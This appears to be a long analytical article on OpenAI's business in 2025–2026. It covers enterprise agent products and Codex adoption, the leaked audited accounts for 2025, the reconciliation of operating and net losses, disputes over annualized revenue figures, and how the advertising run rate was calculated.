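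An 11% success rate is useful in this field because a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a batch of 20 has about a 90% chance of containing at least one that binds. Specialized models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the result was not due to the general model alone. Binding is also only an early step toward a drug.

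Besides GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI offered hospital researchers a plugin that searches nine official sources, including the clinical trials register ClinicalTrials.gov and the research database PubMed. Teams can use it to find trials that are recruiting patients and compare their entry criteria. Friar's September post gives figures for OpenAI's business customers and weekly users, but not for scientists who use its products.

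She did report that by mid-August, the AI agents used by OpenAI's own researchers were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labor. This ratio measures effort, so a day an agent spends on a failed experiment counts as much as one that leads to a better model. OpenAI's researchers also get early access to its models and don't pay to use them, so other laboratories may find such heavy use impractical.

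### Agents and coding tools for business

OpenAI's enterprise products in 2026 centered on agents, which carry out multi-step tasks instead of only answering questions. In April, Denise Dresser, then the company's chief revenue officer, described its strategy in *The next phase of enterprise AI* (Dresser, 2026), writing that customers were tired of separate AI tools that did not work together. To address this, OpenAI offered Frontier, a platform on which a company can build agents, connect them to its data and control what they may do. Frontier's customers included Oracle, the insurer State Farm and the ride-hailing company Uber.

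OpenAI offered individual workers ChatGPT Work, which can gather information from several sources and draft a presentation for review, and Codex, its coding agent. Codex had 3 million weekly users in April, more than five times as many as at the start of the year.

OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reported in August that Codex produced 64% of the text that Codex and ChatGPT generated for enterprise customers in June. Codex was also spreading beyond programmers. Since February, its weekly users had grown 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in sales, compared with fivefold in engineering. The largest multiples probably reflect tiny starting numbers. If a company went from one lawyer and 200 engineers on Codex to 108 lawyers and 1,000 engineers, it would match those rates, but engineers would still make up about 90% of the two groups.

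OpenAI also ranked its enterprise customers each month by how much text its products generated per active user. In January, the top 10% of companies generated 2.6 times as much per user as companies in the middle of the ranking. By June, the top 10% generated 8.3 times as much.

Typical companies may still have increased their use of AI. If they doubled it between January and June, the top companies increased theirs more than sixfold. But the light users Friar most needed to reach were falling further behind the leaders. Part of the change comes from measuring use by the amount of text. Agents generate far more text than conversations do, so a company that hands its programming to Codex will rise quickly in the ranking. The amount of text is also an awkward measure of value for OpenAI, which advertises models that finish the same work with fewer tokens.

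OpenAI's examples of savings are impressive but selective. For instance, engineers at the airline Virgin Atlantic used Codex to rewrite old code in 30 minutes instead of two weeks. OpenAI also found that, among public companies in the United States, its enterprise customers had more assets and spent more on research than companies that had not adopted its products. This does not show that AI made them richer, because rich companies can more easily afford to experiment with it.

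### Enterprise revenue passes consumer revenue

Enterprise customers supplied 40% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026. In April, Dresser said their share was more than 40% and expected it to equal the consumer share by the end of the year. On August 14, Friar told shareholders that enterprise revenue had already passed consumer revenue, according to TNW's source at the meeting. OpenAI's total revenue rose 20% in July, "with business customers up 32%".

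OpenAI later told Forlini that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter. It probably meant that the rate doubled during the quarter, rather than since autumn 2025, when enterprise revenue was running at about $3.9 billion a year. Twice that figure would be less than the business was already earning at the start of 2026.

The table is a rough reconstruction based on these statements. It assumes that the two businesses were equal in July, that the 32% refers to revenue from business customers, and that enterprise revenue doubled between the end of June and the end of September. "Consumer" includes advertising.

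| Annualized revenue | Total | Enterprise | Consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | $8 billion | $12 billion |
| June 2026 | $33 billion | $15 billion | $18 billion |
| July 2026 | $40 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| End of September 2026 | $50 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion |

The figures are reasonably consistent, which makes OpenAI's claim of a doubling more believable. They also imply that enterprise revenue almost quadrupled in nine months and that consumer revenue stopped growing after July. Total revenue was flat in October and November, so the rapid growth in enterprise revenue either ended or only offset losses elsewhere.

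OpenAI's enterprise revenue grew mostly because it gained customers. It had 1 million business customers in November 2025 and 2.5 million by early September 2026. If enterprise revenue was then about $25 billion a year, the average customer paid $10,000 a year, compared with about $8,000 at the end of 2025. Established customers could have increased their use by much more than this rise in average spending, because newer customers may be smaller and OpenAI cut some of its prices in July.

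By August, customers were also watching their spending. Friar told shareholders that they had "moved from tokenmaxxing to focusing on cost per unit of intelligence". Tokenmaxxing means encouraging staff to use as much AI as possible, regardless of the results. The change is good for customers and consistent with what finance chiefs had told Friar in January, but deeper adoption may now bring OpenAI less revenue than before. OpenAI also had to manage the change with a new head of sales, since Dresser left the day before the shareholder meeting, after eight months.

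### Competition from Anthropic and Google

A business that learns to use AI well can buy it from one of OpenAI's competitors. Companies already favored Anthropic in January, according to Constellation Research, and Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $30 billion by early April. OpenAI's enterprise business was probably still only half that size in June. This comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's lead, because its total includes consumer revenue and it reports cloud sales gross, but accounting alone can't explain such a large difference.

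OpenAI's faster growth in the summer may have narrowed Anthropic's lead, but it slowed in the autumn. Forlini cited a Wall Street Journal report that attributed the slowdown partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. One early tester praised GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer but preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. Coding matters especially to OpenAI because Codex produces most of the text that its enterprise customers generate. If programmers switch to another company's agent, OpenAI could lose its heaviest users first.

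Google added to the pressure in late November with its Neon model, which was gaining market share according to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so its data may exaggerate how quickly large companies will switch. A company that has built its agents on Frontier and connected them to its internal systems would find it harder to leave. That gives OpenAI a commercial reason to promote the platform, besides its usefulness to customers.

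### What outside surveys show

Surveys by other organizations avoid relying on OpenAI's customers and measures. A quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that in the third quarter, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily.

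The two results are compatible. The Census share counts businesses, so a two-person plumbing firm can weigh as much as a bank with 50,000 staff, while Gallup counts workers, many of whom work for large employers. Some employees also use AI at companies that haven't adopted it. In Gallup's figures, only about three in ten workers who use AI use it every day, which supports Friar's description of shallow use.

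In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey (August 2026) found that 37% of surveyed companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. This is the least favorable evidence for Friar's goal, because she had promised that better intelligence would translate "directly into better outcomes". But the question only separates companies with some effect from companies with none, so a company whose savings from AI grew from $1 million to $50 million would be counted the same way both times. The survey also came out before the end of the third quarter, when OpenAI's enterprise revenue grew fastest, and companies often need time to reorganize work before a new tool affects their profits.

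The surveys measure only AI use and its results, so none of them can show whether the capability gap closed as the models kept improving. In its January report, OpenAI wrote that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would more than triple in a year, and people would have to give AI tasks more than three times as long to keep the gap from growing. The Census figures show AI use rising only gradually. They do not measure how demanding the work is, so a business that uses AI to write one email a week counts the same as one that runs its customer service on agents.

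## June 2026: the audited accounts for 2025

Friar's January post gave OpenAI's annualized revenue but not its recognized revenue, costs or losses. All three became public on June 16, 2026, when Zitron published figures from the company's audited financial statements for 2024 and 2025. He had shared the figures with the Financial Times, which confirmed them with unnamed people familiar with the matter and published *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO* the same day. OpenAI declined to comment.

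The statements themselves are not public. About a week earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the filing in which a company presents its accounts before a planned stock market listing. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it", the company wrote, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. The blog post *Credit Where Credit Is Due* complained that Reuters and other outlets then credited the leaked figures to the Financial Times alone. These outlets' reports all rely on Zitron's documents and the newspaper's sources, so they add no independent confirmation.

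| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 3.5-fold |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 2.8-fold |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.5-fold |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 5.2-fold |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 1.7-fold |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 | 2.7-fold |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | 2.4-fold |

Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver its product, which at OpenAI is mostly inference. Research and development includes training new models and paying researchers. In 2025, OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, down from $3.37 in 2024. Research and development made up $1.47 of the 2025 figure. Sales and marketing was the only cost category that grew faster than revenue.

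OpenAI's 2025 revenue was only 3% above the $12.7 billion it had told investors that year to expect. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that revenue had beaten a lower, internal target of $10 billion.

### How $13 billion and $20 billion can both be right

OpenAI's recognized revenue for 2025 was about a third lower than the annualized $20 billion that Friar reported. Ordinary growth during the year is enough to explain the difference, though Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Growing Fast. Its Losses Are Growing Faster* suggested that "funky business math" probably explained it.

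The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was bringing in $2 billion a month by the end of 2025. If its sales had been $0.53 billion in January and had grown by a little over 12% every month, they would have reached $1.91 billion in December and totaled $13.07 billion for the year. The table compares this hypothetical path with the run rates that OpenAI or the press reported at the time.

| Month in 2025 | Monthly sales on this path | Multiplied by 12 | Reported run rate |
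|---|---|---|---|
| January | $0.53 billion | $6.4 billion | $5.5 billion to $6 billion (December 2024) |
| May | $0.84 billion | $10.1 billion | $10 billion (announced in June) |
| August | $1.20 billion | $14.4 billion | $13 billion |
| December | $1.91 billion | $22.9 billion | more than $20 billion |

The path is somewhat high in the later months. OpenAI's run rate in June 2025 excluded Microsoft licensing and large one-time deals, but recognized revenue includes both. If Friar's figure excluded them too, her $20 billion would be less than twelve times total December sales.

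Sales may also have grown more evenly. A straight-line rise from $0.48 billion in January to $1.7 billion in December would give the same yearly total and annualized December revenue of $20.4 billion. The total is consistent with Friar's figure but does not confirm it to the nearest billion. Revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or $1.9 billion a month, suggests that the Financial Times rounded the December figure up.

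The same check works for 2024. If OpenAI's annualized revenue grew by a steady percentage each month from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $6 billion a year later, its revenue for 2024 would have been about $3.8 billion. If it instead reached $5.5 billion, the figure OpenAI gave in June 2025, revenue for the year would have been $3.6 billion. The audited figure, $3.7 billion, is between the two.

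The Financial Times' figure for revenue at the end of 2024, $1 billion a quarter or $4 billion a year, is inconsistent with OpenAI's growth that year. The other three quarters would then have averaged $0.9 billion, so revenue would have barely grown in a year when OpenAI's run rate roughly tripled.

OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, which is the figure to compare with the year's costs. Subtracting the $34 billion of costs from the annualized $20 billion would give a loss of $14 billion, a third less than the actual operating loss. The $20 billion measures how fast OpenAI was earning money at the end of the year, so it is the better starting point for a forecast of 2026.

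The accounts also settled a dispute about whether the $13 billion was real. As late as April 2026, Zitron had called it "very unlikely" because OpenAI would have needed to make $8 billion in a single quarter. He relied on leaked figures from Microsoft's cloud business. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* includes some of these, reporting that OpenAI paid Microsoft $493.8 million in 2024 and $865.9 million in the first three quarters of 2025 as part of a 20% revenue share.

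If the share applied to all of OpenAI's revenue, these payments would imply revenue of $2.5 billion in 2024 and $4.3 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Audited revenue for 2024 was about 50% higher than the payments implied. OpenAI probably either did not owe the share on all its revenue or paid some of it later, so the payments were a poor guide to its revenue. *Credit Where Credit Is Due* argued that Zitron's own scoop had disproved his accusation that OpenAI was misleading people about its revenue, which is correct for the $13 billion figure.

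### Gross margin

OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of revenue, rose from 28% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. Its gross profit was $1.05 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024, and $5.57 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025.

The Decoder had earlier relayed figures showing the opposite trend. OpenAI's "adjusted" gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, against a target of 46%, because demand exceeded expectations and the company had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice. Inference costs quadrupled over the year, while the audited cost of revenue less than tripled.

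The most likely explanation is that the adjusted margin deducts inference costs that OpenAI records elsewhere in its accounts. Sacra puts inference costs at $8.4 billion in 2025, which is $0.9 billion more than the audited cost of revenue. If that was four times the 2024 level, inference cost $2.1 billion in 2024. Subtracting only inference costs from audited revenue gives margins of 43% in 2024 and 36% in 2025, both three percentage points above the adjusted margins.

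Some of the missing inference cost may be recorded in sales and marketing. In March 2026, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of OpenAI's sales and marketing costs after excluding the compute used to serve free users, which suggests that its earlier figure had included that compute. A company can reasonably count the cost of a free service as marketing, but the choice affects its gross margin. Moving $1.3 billion from sales and marketing to cost of revenue would reduce the 2025 gross margin from 43% to 33% without changing the operating loss.

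OpenAI also uses a third measure internally, the "compute margin", which subtracts only the cost of running models for paying users. The Information reported that this margin improved during 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Together, the three measures suggest that OpenAI was earning more on each paying customer while the cost of serving everyone else rose quickly.

The operating loss avoids this problem because it includes every category of cost. It fell from 237% of revenue in 2024 to 160% in 2025, although it more than doubled in dollars.

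### From the operating loss to the net loss

Many headlines used the net loss of $38.5 billion, which was much larger than the operating loss. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026) is one example. The table reconciles the two losses.

| Step | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | 20.92 |
| Revaluation of investors' rights | + 41.55 |
| Interest and other items | − 2.12 |
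| Net loss of the whole group | 60.35 |
| Part assigned to "noncontrolling members capital" | − 17.87 |
| Part assigned to "redeemable noncontrolling interests" | − 3.95 |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 38.53 |

The revaluation came from OpenAI's unusual legal structure. Until late 2025, its investors held rights that could convert into shares, rather than ordinary shares. American accounting rules treat such rights as a debt to the investors, and a company must update the value of that debt as its own value changes. If an investor pays $1 billion for rights in a company worth $100 billion and the company's value then triples, the rights are worth $3 billion. The company records a $2 billion loss, even though it has paid out no money.

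OpenAI then became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the charge should not recur. The Financial Times' source put the charge at roughly $30 billion, compared with $41.55 billion in the accounts. The accounts' figure also includes warrants, so the source may have meant only the convertible rights. The lower figure could also be OpenAI's share of the charge after it assigned some of the loss to other holders. Neither Zitron nor the newspaper explained the difference.

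The last two deductions also puzzled Zitron, who described them as removing costs. In ordinary group accounts, they would divide the loss among owners without reducing it. If a parent company owns 70% of a subsidiary that loses $10 billion, the group reports the full $10 billion loss and then assigns $3 billion of it to the subsidiary's other owners. OpenAI assigned $21.82 billion of its 2025 loss to other holders in this way. For 2024, it assigned them $3.74 billion of its $8.84 billion net loss, which left $5.09 billion. Zitron's figures do not show who the holders are or how OpenAI calculated their shares.

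The eightfold increase reported in headlines, from $5.09 billion to $38.53 billion, mostly reflects investors' higher opinion of OpenAI. It is a poor measure of the business, whose operating loss rose 2.4-fold.

### The $8 billion adjusted loss

The Financial Times' source also said that OpenAI's 2025 loss was much smaller, at $8 billion, without the revaluation and other non-cash expenses. Those other expenses included computing credits from Microsoft, which let OpenAI use Microsoft's machines without paying cash at the time, and shares given to staff as pay.

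The $8 billion figure makes more sense as the $20.92 billion operating loss minus about $13 billion of non-cash expenses than as the $38.5 billion net loss minus the $30 billion charge, staff shares and credits. Subtracting the charge from the net loss gives $8.5 billion, which would leave only $0.5 billion for staff shares and credits. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew* reports that staff shares alone cost $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025. If they cost as much in the second half, they account for $5 billion of the non-cash expenses, and credits and other items for about $8 billion.

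This reading also explains why the audited costs were $12 billion higher than OpenAI's forecast. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected to spend about $22 billion that year and lose $9 billion. Revenue of $13 billion and an adjusted loss of $8 billion imply spending of $21 billion, which is close to the forecast, so OpenAI had probably left non-cash expenses out of the forecast too. The adjusted loss also matches OpenAI's reported cash burn of $8 billion for 2025.

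The $8 billion is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much more money went out than came in, but it understates what the business cost to run. Staff shares reduce the existing owners' stake in OpenAI, and employees would want more cash if they did not get them. OpenAI used the credits for computing, and it will have to pay cash for similar work when they run out. The revaluation is the only item in the adjustment that has little to do with developing and selling AI.

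*Credit Where Credit Is Due* compared the $8 billion with the $5 billion loss for 2024 and concluded that losses had grown by roughly 60%. That comparison is unreliable because the 2024 figure still includes staff shares and other non-cash expenses. The Financial Times did not give an adjusted loss for 2024.

### Payments between OpenAI, Microsoft and SoftBank

Half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were for services from Microsoft, which is also one of its largest shareholders. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* calculated Microsoft's share of each cost category.

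| Category | OpenAI's total cost | Owed or paid to Microsoft | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $7.5 billion | $6.05 billion | 81% |
| Research and development | $19.18 billion | $10.59 billion | 55% |
| Sales and marketing | $5.73 billion | $0.53 billion | 9% |
| General and administrative | $1.57 billion | $0.04 billion | 3% |
| Total | $34.0 billion | $17.2 billion | 51% |

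Zitron believes the $10.59 billion for research mostly paid for training models. The $6.05 billion under cost of revenue probably combines inference with Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales. That mixture may be why the $17.2 billion exceeds the $16.3 billion that earlier reports gave for OpenAI's entire 2025 cloud bill.

These amounts are expenses, although Zitron wrote that OpenAI "paid" them, and OpenAI may have covered part of them with credits. Microsoft supplied half of what OpenAI used, and OpenAI still owed it $3.64 billion at the end of the year, equal to about two and a half months of expenses at the 2025 rate.

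OpenAI's expenses with Microsoft were about a third larger than its entire revenue. Microsoft paid OpenAI far less, $303 million in 2025, and SoftBank paid it $867 million. Zitron reported these amounts only as payments, but Cape Fear Advisors counts both as revenue, which would mean that about 9% of OpenAI's revenue came from two of its largest investors.

If the amounts from the two investors were revenue, they are relevant to the fear of circular financing, but their effect was limited. Without them, OpenAI's revenue would still have been $11.9 billion, more than three times the total for 2024. SoftBank's $867 million was only about 2% of the $40 billion it had invested. The connection is much closer on the cost side, because the money OpenAI raises from investors goes largely to a supplier that is itself an investor.

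The $303 million may be Microsoft's payment for selling products that use OpenAI's models. At the 20% rate that applied before 2026, that would mean sales of about $1.5 billion. The $303 million was only 2.3% of OpenAI's $13 billion in revenue for the year.

### Pessimistic and optimistic readings

Zitron called OpenAI's condition "deeply concerning" and saw no path to profit. The best support for this view is that revenue rose by $9.4 billion from 2024 to 2025 while costs rose by $21.5 billion, so each additional dollar of revenue came with about $2.30 of additional costs. A business can't continue like that without constantly raising money.

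OpenAI would have had an operating loss of $1.7 billion in 2025 even if it had done no research. It had $5.57 billion left after the cost of revenue and spent $7.3 billion on sales, marketing and administration. This makes it harder to accept Friar's November 2025 claim that OpenAI could break even if it wanted to. For that to be true, the company would have had to cut its marketing budget by 30% as well as ending all research, or Friar would have had to leave out shares given to staff and other non-cash costs.

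The optimistic reading is that OpenAI would eventually become profitable if revenue kept growing faster than costs. Gross profit grew more than fivefold in 2025 and equaled 29% of research and development spending, up from 13% in 2024. *Credit Where Credit Is Due* overstated the improvement by saying the operating loss was shrinking, when it shrank only as a share of revenue. The trend depends on revenue growing quickly every year, while much of OpenAI's future spending is already under contract.

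OpenAI ended 2025 with about $25 billion in cash, which Cape Fear Advisors estimated would cover a little over a year of operating losses. Operating losses overstate how fast cash runs out, since the company burned only $8 billion in 2025. But Cape Fear Advisors also cited projected cash burn of $25 billion to $27 billion for 2026, which would use up that cash within about a year. The March funding round, which closed before the accounts leaked, had already removed the immediate danger of running out.

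Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, thought the leaked numbers looked bad by any normal standard but added little to what investors already broadly knew. She preferred to reserve judgment until OpenAI published final versions. Publication now looks further off. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning toward delaying its listing until 2027, partly because its advisers were worried about volatile technology shares. Zitron updated his article on August 26 and left the figures unchanged.

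## September to December 2026: a corrected run rate and a flat autumn

The leaked accounts end in December 2025. For 2026, outsiders have to rely on figures that OpenAI gave investors, most of which reached the press through unnamed sources. By these figures, OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $20 billion at the start of the year to about $50 billion at the end of September, and then stopped growing. For nine days in the autumn, several news outlets reported it as almost $70 billion.

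### From $20 billion to $50 billion

OpenAI's run rate had reached $25 billion by February, according to reporting by The Information cited in The Daily Upside's *As Costs Mount OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win*. By mid-August it was above $40 billion. On November 10, the company told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported the figure, relying on one person familiar with the matter. Sacra puts revenue at $5.7 billion for the first quarter and $6.7 billion for the second.

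If revenue rises steadily, a quarter's revenue multiplied by four should fall between the run rates at its start and its end.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Multiplied by 4 | Run rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $22.8 billion | more than $20 billion at the start, $25 billion in February |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $26.8 billion | about $29 billion at the end |
| Third | $10 billion | $40 billion | more than $40 billion in mid-August, about $50 billion at the end |

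The $29 billion is an estimate. Friar told investors that the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September, and $50 billion divided by 1.7 is $29.4 billion. If the run rate rose steadily from there to $50 billion, revenue for the quarter would be $9.9 billion, almost exactly what OpenAI reported.

Growth was slow in the spring, partly because OpenAI lost a source of income. Around April, under a revised agreement with Microsoft, it stopped receiving a share of the money Microsoft earns by selling OpenAI's models to Azure customers, according to *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026). Sacra had estimated that share at about 10% of OpenAI's revenue, or $2.5 billion a year at February's pace. That estimate may be too high, since the audited accounts show only $303 million from Microsoft in all of 2025.

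A person with knowledge of the August figure later told The Information that it still included this Azure revenue, four months after the payments stopped. The amount was probably small. Sacra reports that the run rate grew 35% from the end of June to mid-August, and 35% growth from $29.4 billion gives $39.7 billion without any adjustment.

### The $70 billion figure

On September 29, Axios reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion (Mills, 2026). Sources familiar with the company's finances said it had grown by more than 70% since the start of the third quarter. On October 8, the Financial Times reported that annualized revenue at the end of September was in fact approaching $50 billion. Reuters confirmed the lower figure the same day in a report carried by KSL, citing a person familiar with the matter.

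The outlets gave different accounts of where the higher figure had come from.

| Outlet | Origin of the $70 billion |
|---|---|
| Financial Times | OpenAI's investors, who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic |
| CNN | not OpenAI, according to a source familiar with the documents |
| The Information | one investor's estimate, made after Friar gave the 70% growth rate |
| Reuters | OpenAI, which had indicated it to investors at a separate event |
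| Axios | information shared with investors who wanted a figure comparable to Anthropic's |

Anthropic reports its cloud sales gross, so the comparison would have required adding cloud sales to OpenAI's total. Mills called this an attempt to "gross up" the number.

But partners' ordinary fees could hardly explain a $20 billion gap. Anthropic's cloud partners keep about 16% of each sale. If OpenAI's partners kept the same share, they would have to sell $125 billion a year to produce that gap, far more than the $70 billion total. The adjustment can explain the gap only if it adds about $20 billion a year in sales that bring OpenAI little or nothing, such as Microsoft's Azure sales since April, and nobody has published a figure for those sales.

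The Information's account fits the arithmetic better. An investor who applied Friar's 70% growth to the $40 billion reported in August would get $68 billion, consistent with "nearing $70 billion". That would have been a mistake, because the August figure already included about half of the quarter's growth. No source has confirmed that the investor did this, and sources for Axios and Reuters gave the comparison with Anthropic as the reason.

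Whatever its source, the $70 billion figure did not reflect the revenue OpenAI records. A run rate that rose 70% to $70 billion would have started the quarter at $41 billion and brought in about $14 billion, but OpenAI reported $10 billion. OpenAI did not dispute the higher figure while it was circulating, according to The Information, although the company was raising money at the time.

On October 9, a day after the correction, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had given investors the same figure as a forecast, telling them it expected a run rate of $70 billion or more by the end of the year.

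### One sale, two revenue figures

Suppose a customer pays $100 to use an AI model through a cloud provider, the provider keeps $16, and running the model costs the developer $50. Anthropic would report this sale gross, while OpenAI reports certain partner sales net.

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Provider's cut | $16 expense | already subtracted |
| Cost of running the model | $50 | $50 |
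| Profit | $34 | $34 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 34% | 40% |

Gross reporting makes a company look bigger, and net reporting makes it look more profitable for its size.

Both companies comply with American accounting rules, according to Mills. McKenna, the accounting professor, told Axios that the test of who controls the service depends partly on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

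If a bank buys the model under its contract with Amazon, pays Amazon's price and calls Amazon when something breaks, Amazon looks like the seller and the developer like its supplier. If the developer sets the price, runs the model and deals with failures, while Amazon only sends the bill, the developer looks like the seller. Contracts often combine features of both. Net reporting is easiest to defend for OpenAI's past Azure income. Microsoft has its own right to sell the models, which Sacra says lasts through 2032, so OpenAI's share resembled a royalty on Microsoft's product.

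KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* states the difference more strongly, saying that OpenAI excludes revenue from sales through partners such as Amazon and Google. Taken literally, this would mean OpenAI leaves out money it receives. Mills's version, in which OpenAI records its own share, is more likely to be right.

### Which method the January figure used

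Friar did not say in January whether her $20 billion was gross or net. It was most likely net, because it fits the audited revenue of $13.07 billion for 2025 and revenue of $5.7 billion in the following quarter without adding any partner sales.

The choice would have made little difference then. If the $303 million from Microsoft was OpenAI's 20% share of Azure sales, counting those sales in full would have added $1.2 billion to 2025 revenue, or about 9%. Nine percent of $20 billion is about $1.8 billion.

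It is less clear whether the $20 billion included OpenAI's share of the Azure sales, as the August figure reportedly did. If it did, the growth from $20 billion to $50 billion slightly understates how fast the rest of the business grew, because OpenAI no longer had that income in September.

### October and November

The Wall Street Journal reported on December 3 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. According to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, one of the Journal's sources said this was about 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook. Neither consumers nor businesses had increased their spending as much as the company expected.

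If $50 billion was 20% below the outlook, OpenAI had expected about $62.5 billion. This matches the forecast it gave investors in October, because steady growth from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December would have passed $62.6 billion at the end of November. The plan required OpenAI to grow about 12% a month, down from 19% a month in the third quarter. After two flat months, it would need to grow 40% in December to reach $70 billion.

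The Journal's sources blamed the disappointing reception of GPT-6.2. That can explain only part of the stall, because OpenAI released the model in November, as Mowshowitz (November 2026) noted in *AI #195*, and revenue was already flat in October. Price cuts may also have contributed. Bloomberg credited "aggressive price cuts" with helping growth in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), but lower prices reduce revenue once customers stop increasing their use.

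An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company was in the "very early stages" of realizing the technology's economic potential. He pointed to fast growth in advertising and new opportunities in areas such as cybersecurity. OpenAI also told Forlini that it was becoming "increasingly diversified". None of these statements contradicts the $50 billion figure.

The stall has little effect on revenue for 2026. Three months at a $50 billion pace would bring in $12.5 billion and take the year's total to $34.9 billion, in line with the $35 billion that OpenAI projected, according to EconoTimes. Growth to a $70 billion pace would have brought in about $14.9 billion, only $2.4 billion more. The effect on 2027 is much larger, because another year at the November pace would bring in $50 billion, less than half of the roughly $105 billion OpenAI expects.

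*OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) also gave a new description of how OpenAI calculates its run rate. According to the article, the company takes what it earns from active subscriptions in a recent period and adds customers' projected usage over a year, based on recent data. The Information had described a simpler method, in which OpenAI multiplies four weeks of total revenue by 13.

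The difference could be important, because a projection can include growth that has not happened yet. OpenAI's run rates through September do not seem to include such growth, since they closely match quarterly revenue. The fourth-quarter results will allow the same check on November's run rate. If the $50 billion is accurate and December is no better, fourth-quarter revenue should be about $12.5 billion.

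### Losses in the third quarter

Reports gave two figures for OpenAI's third-quarter loss. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the Journal saw documents showing an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. Landymore gave an operating loss of $13.5 billion. The $2.6 billion difference equals the value of shares given to staff as pay, which the adjusted figure leaves out, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

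| | Second quarter | Third quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion | + $3.3 billion |
| Costs, excluding staff shares | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion | + $4.1 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion | + $0.8 billion |
| Loss as a share of revenue | 150% | 109% | |

OpenAI added $1.24 of costs for each additional dollar of revenue. The ratio for 2025 was about $2.30, though that included the cost of staff shares. The trend was therefore improving, but losses still grew with revenue. Including staff shares, the third-quarter loss was 135% of revenue, compared with 160% for all of 2025.

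A flat autumn makes further improvement difficult. Fourth-quarter revenue would still rise to $12.5 billion, because revenue began the quarter at a faster pace than its third-quarter average. But if costs rose by another $4.1 billion, the adjusted loss would grow to $12.5 billion. After that, if sales stayed flat, any increase in costs would increase the loss by the same amount.

### Advertising and Cyber Monday

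OpenAI's advertising run rate depended heavily on the period the company chose to annualize. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on August 31 that ads in ChatGPT had reached $1 billion of annualized revenue in less than 200 days. In early December, Friar put the rate at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holidays. *OpenAI gana millones con la publicidad de ChatGPT* (2026), from the Argentine business site iProUP, reported her explanation that the $3 billion rate was based on sales from a single day, Cyber Monday.

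A $3 billion run rate works out to $8.2 million a day, and a $2 billion run rate to $5.5 million. Cyber Monday therefore brought in about $2.7 million more than an ordinary day. The table shows the result for longer periods, assuming all the other days were ordinary.

| Period ending November 30 | Ad revenue | Multiplied by | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Monday | $8.2 million | 365 | $3 billion |
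| One week | $41.1 million | 52 | $2.14 billion |
| Four weeks | $156.2 million | 13 | $2.03 billion |

An extra $2.7 million in one day adds $1 billion to the run rate if OpenAI annualizes that day's revenue, but only about $30 million if it annualizes four weeks of revenue. The days before Cyber Monday were probably busy too. If Friday, Saturday and Sunday had each matched Cyber Monday, the run rate based on four weeks would be $2.14 billion, still much closer to $2 billion than to $3 billion.

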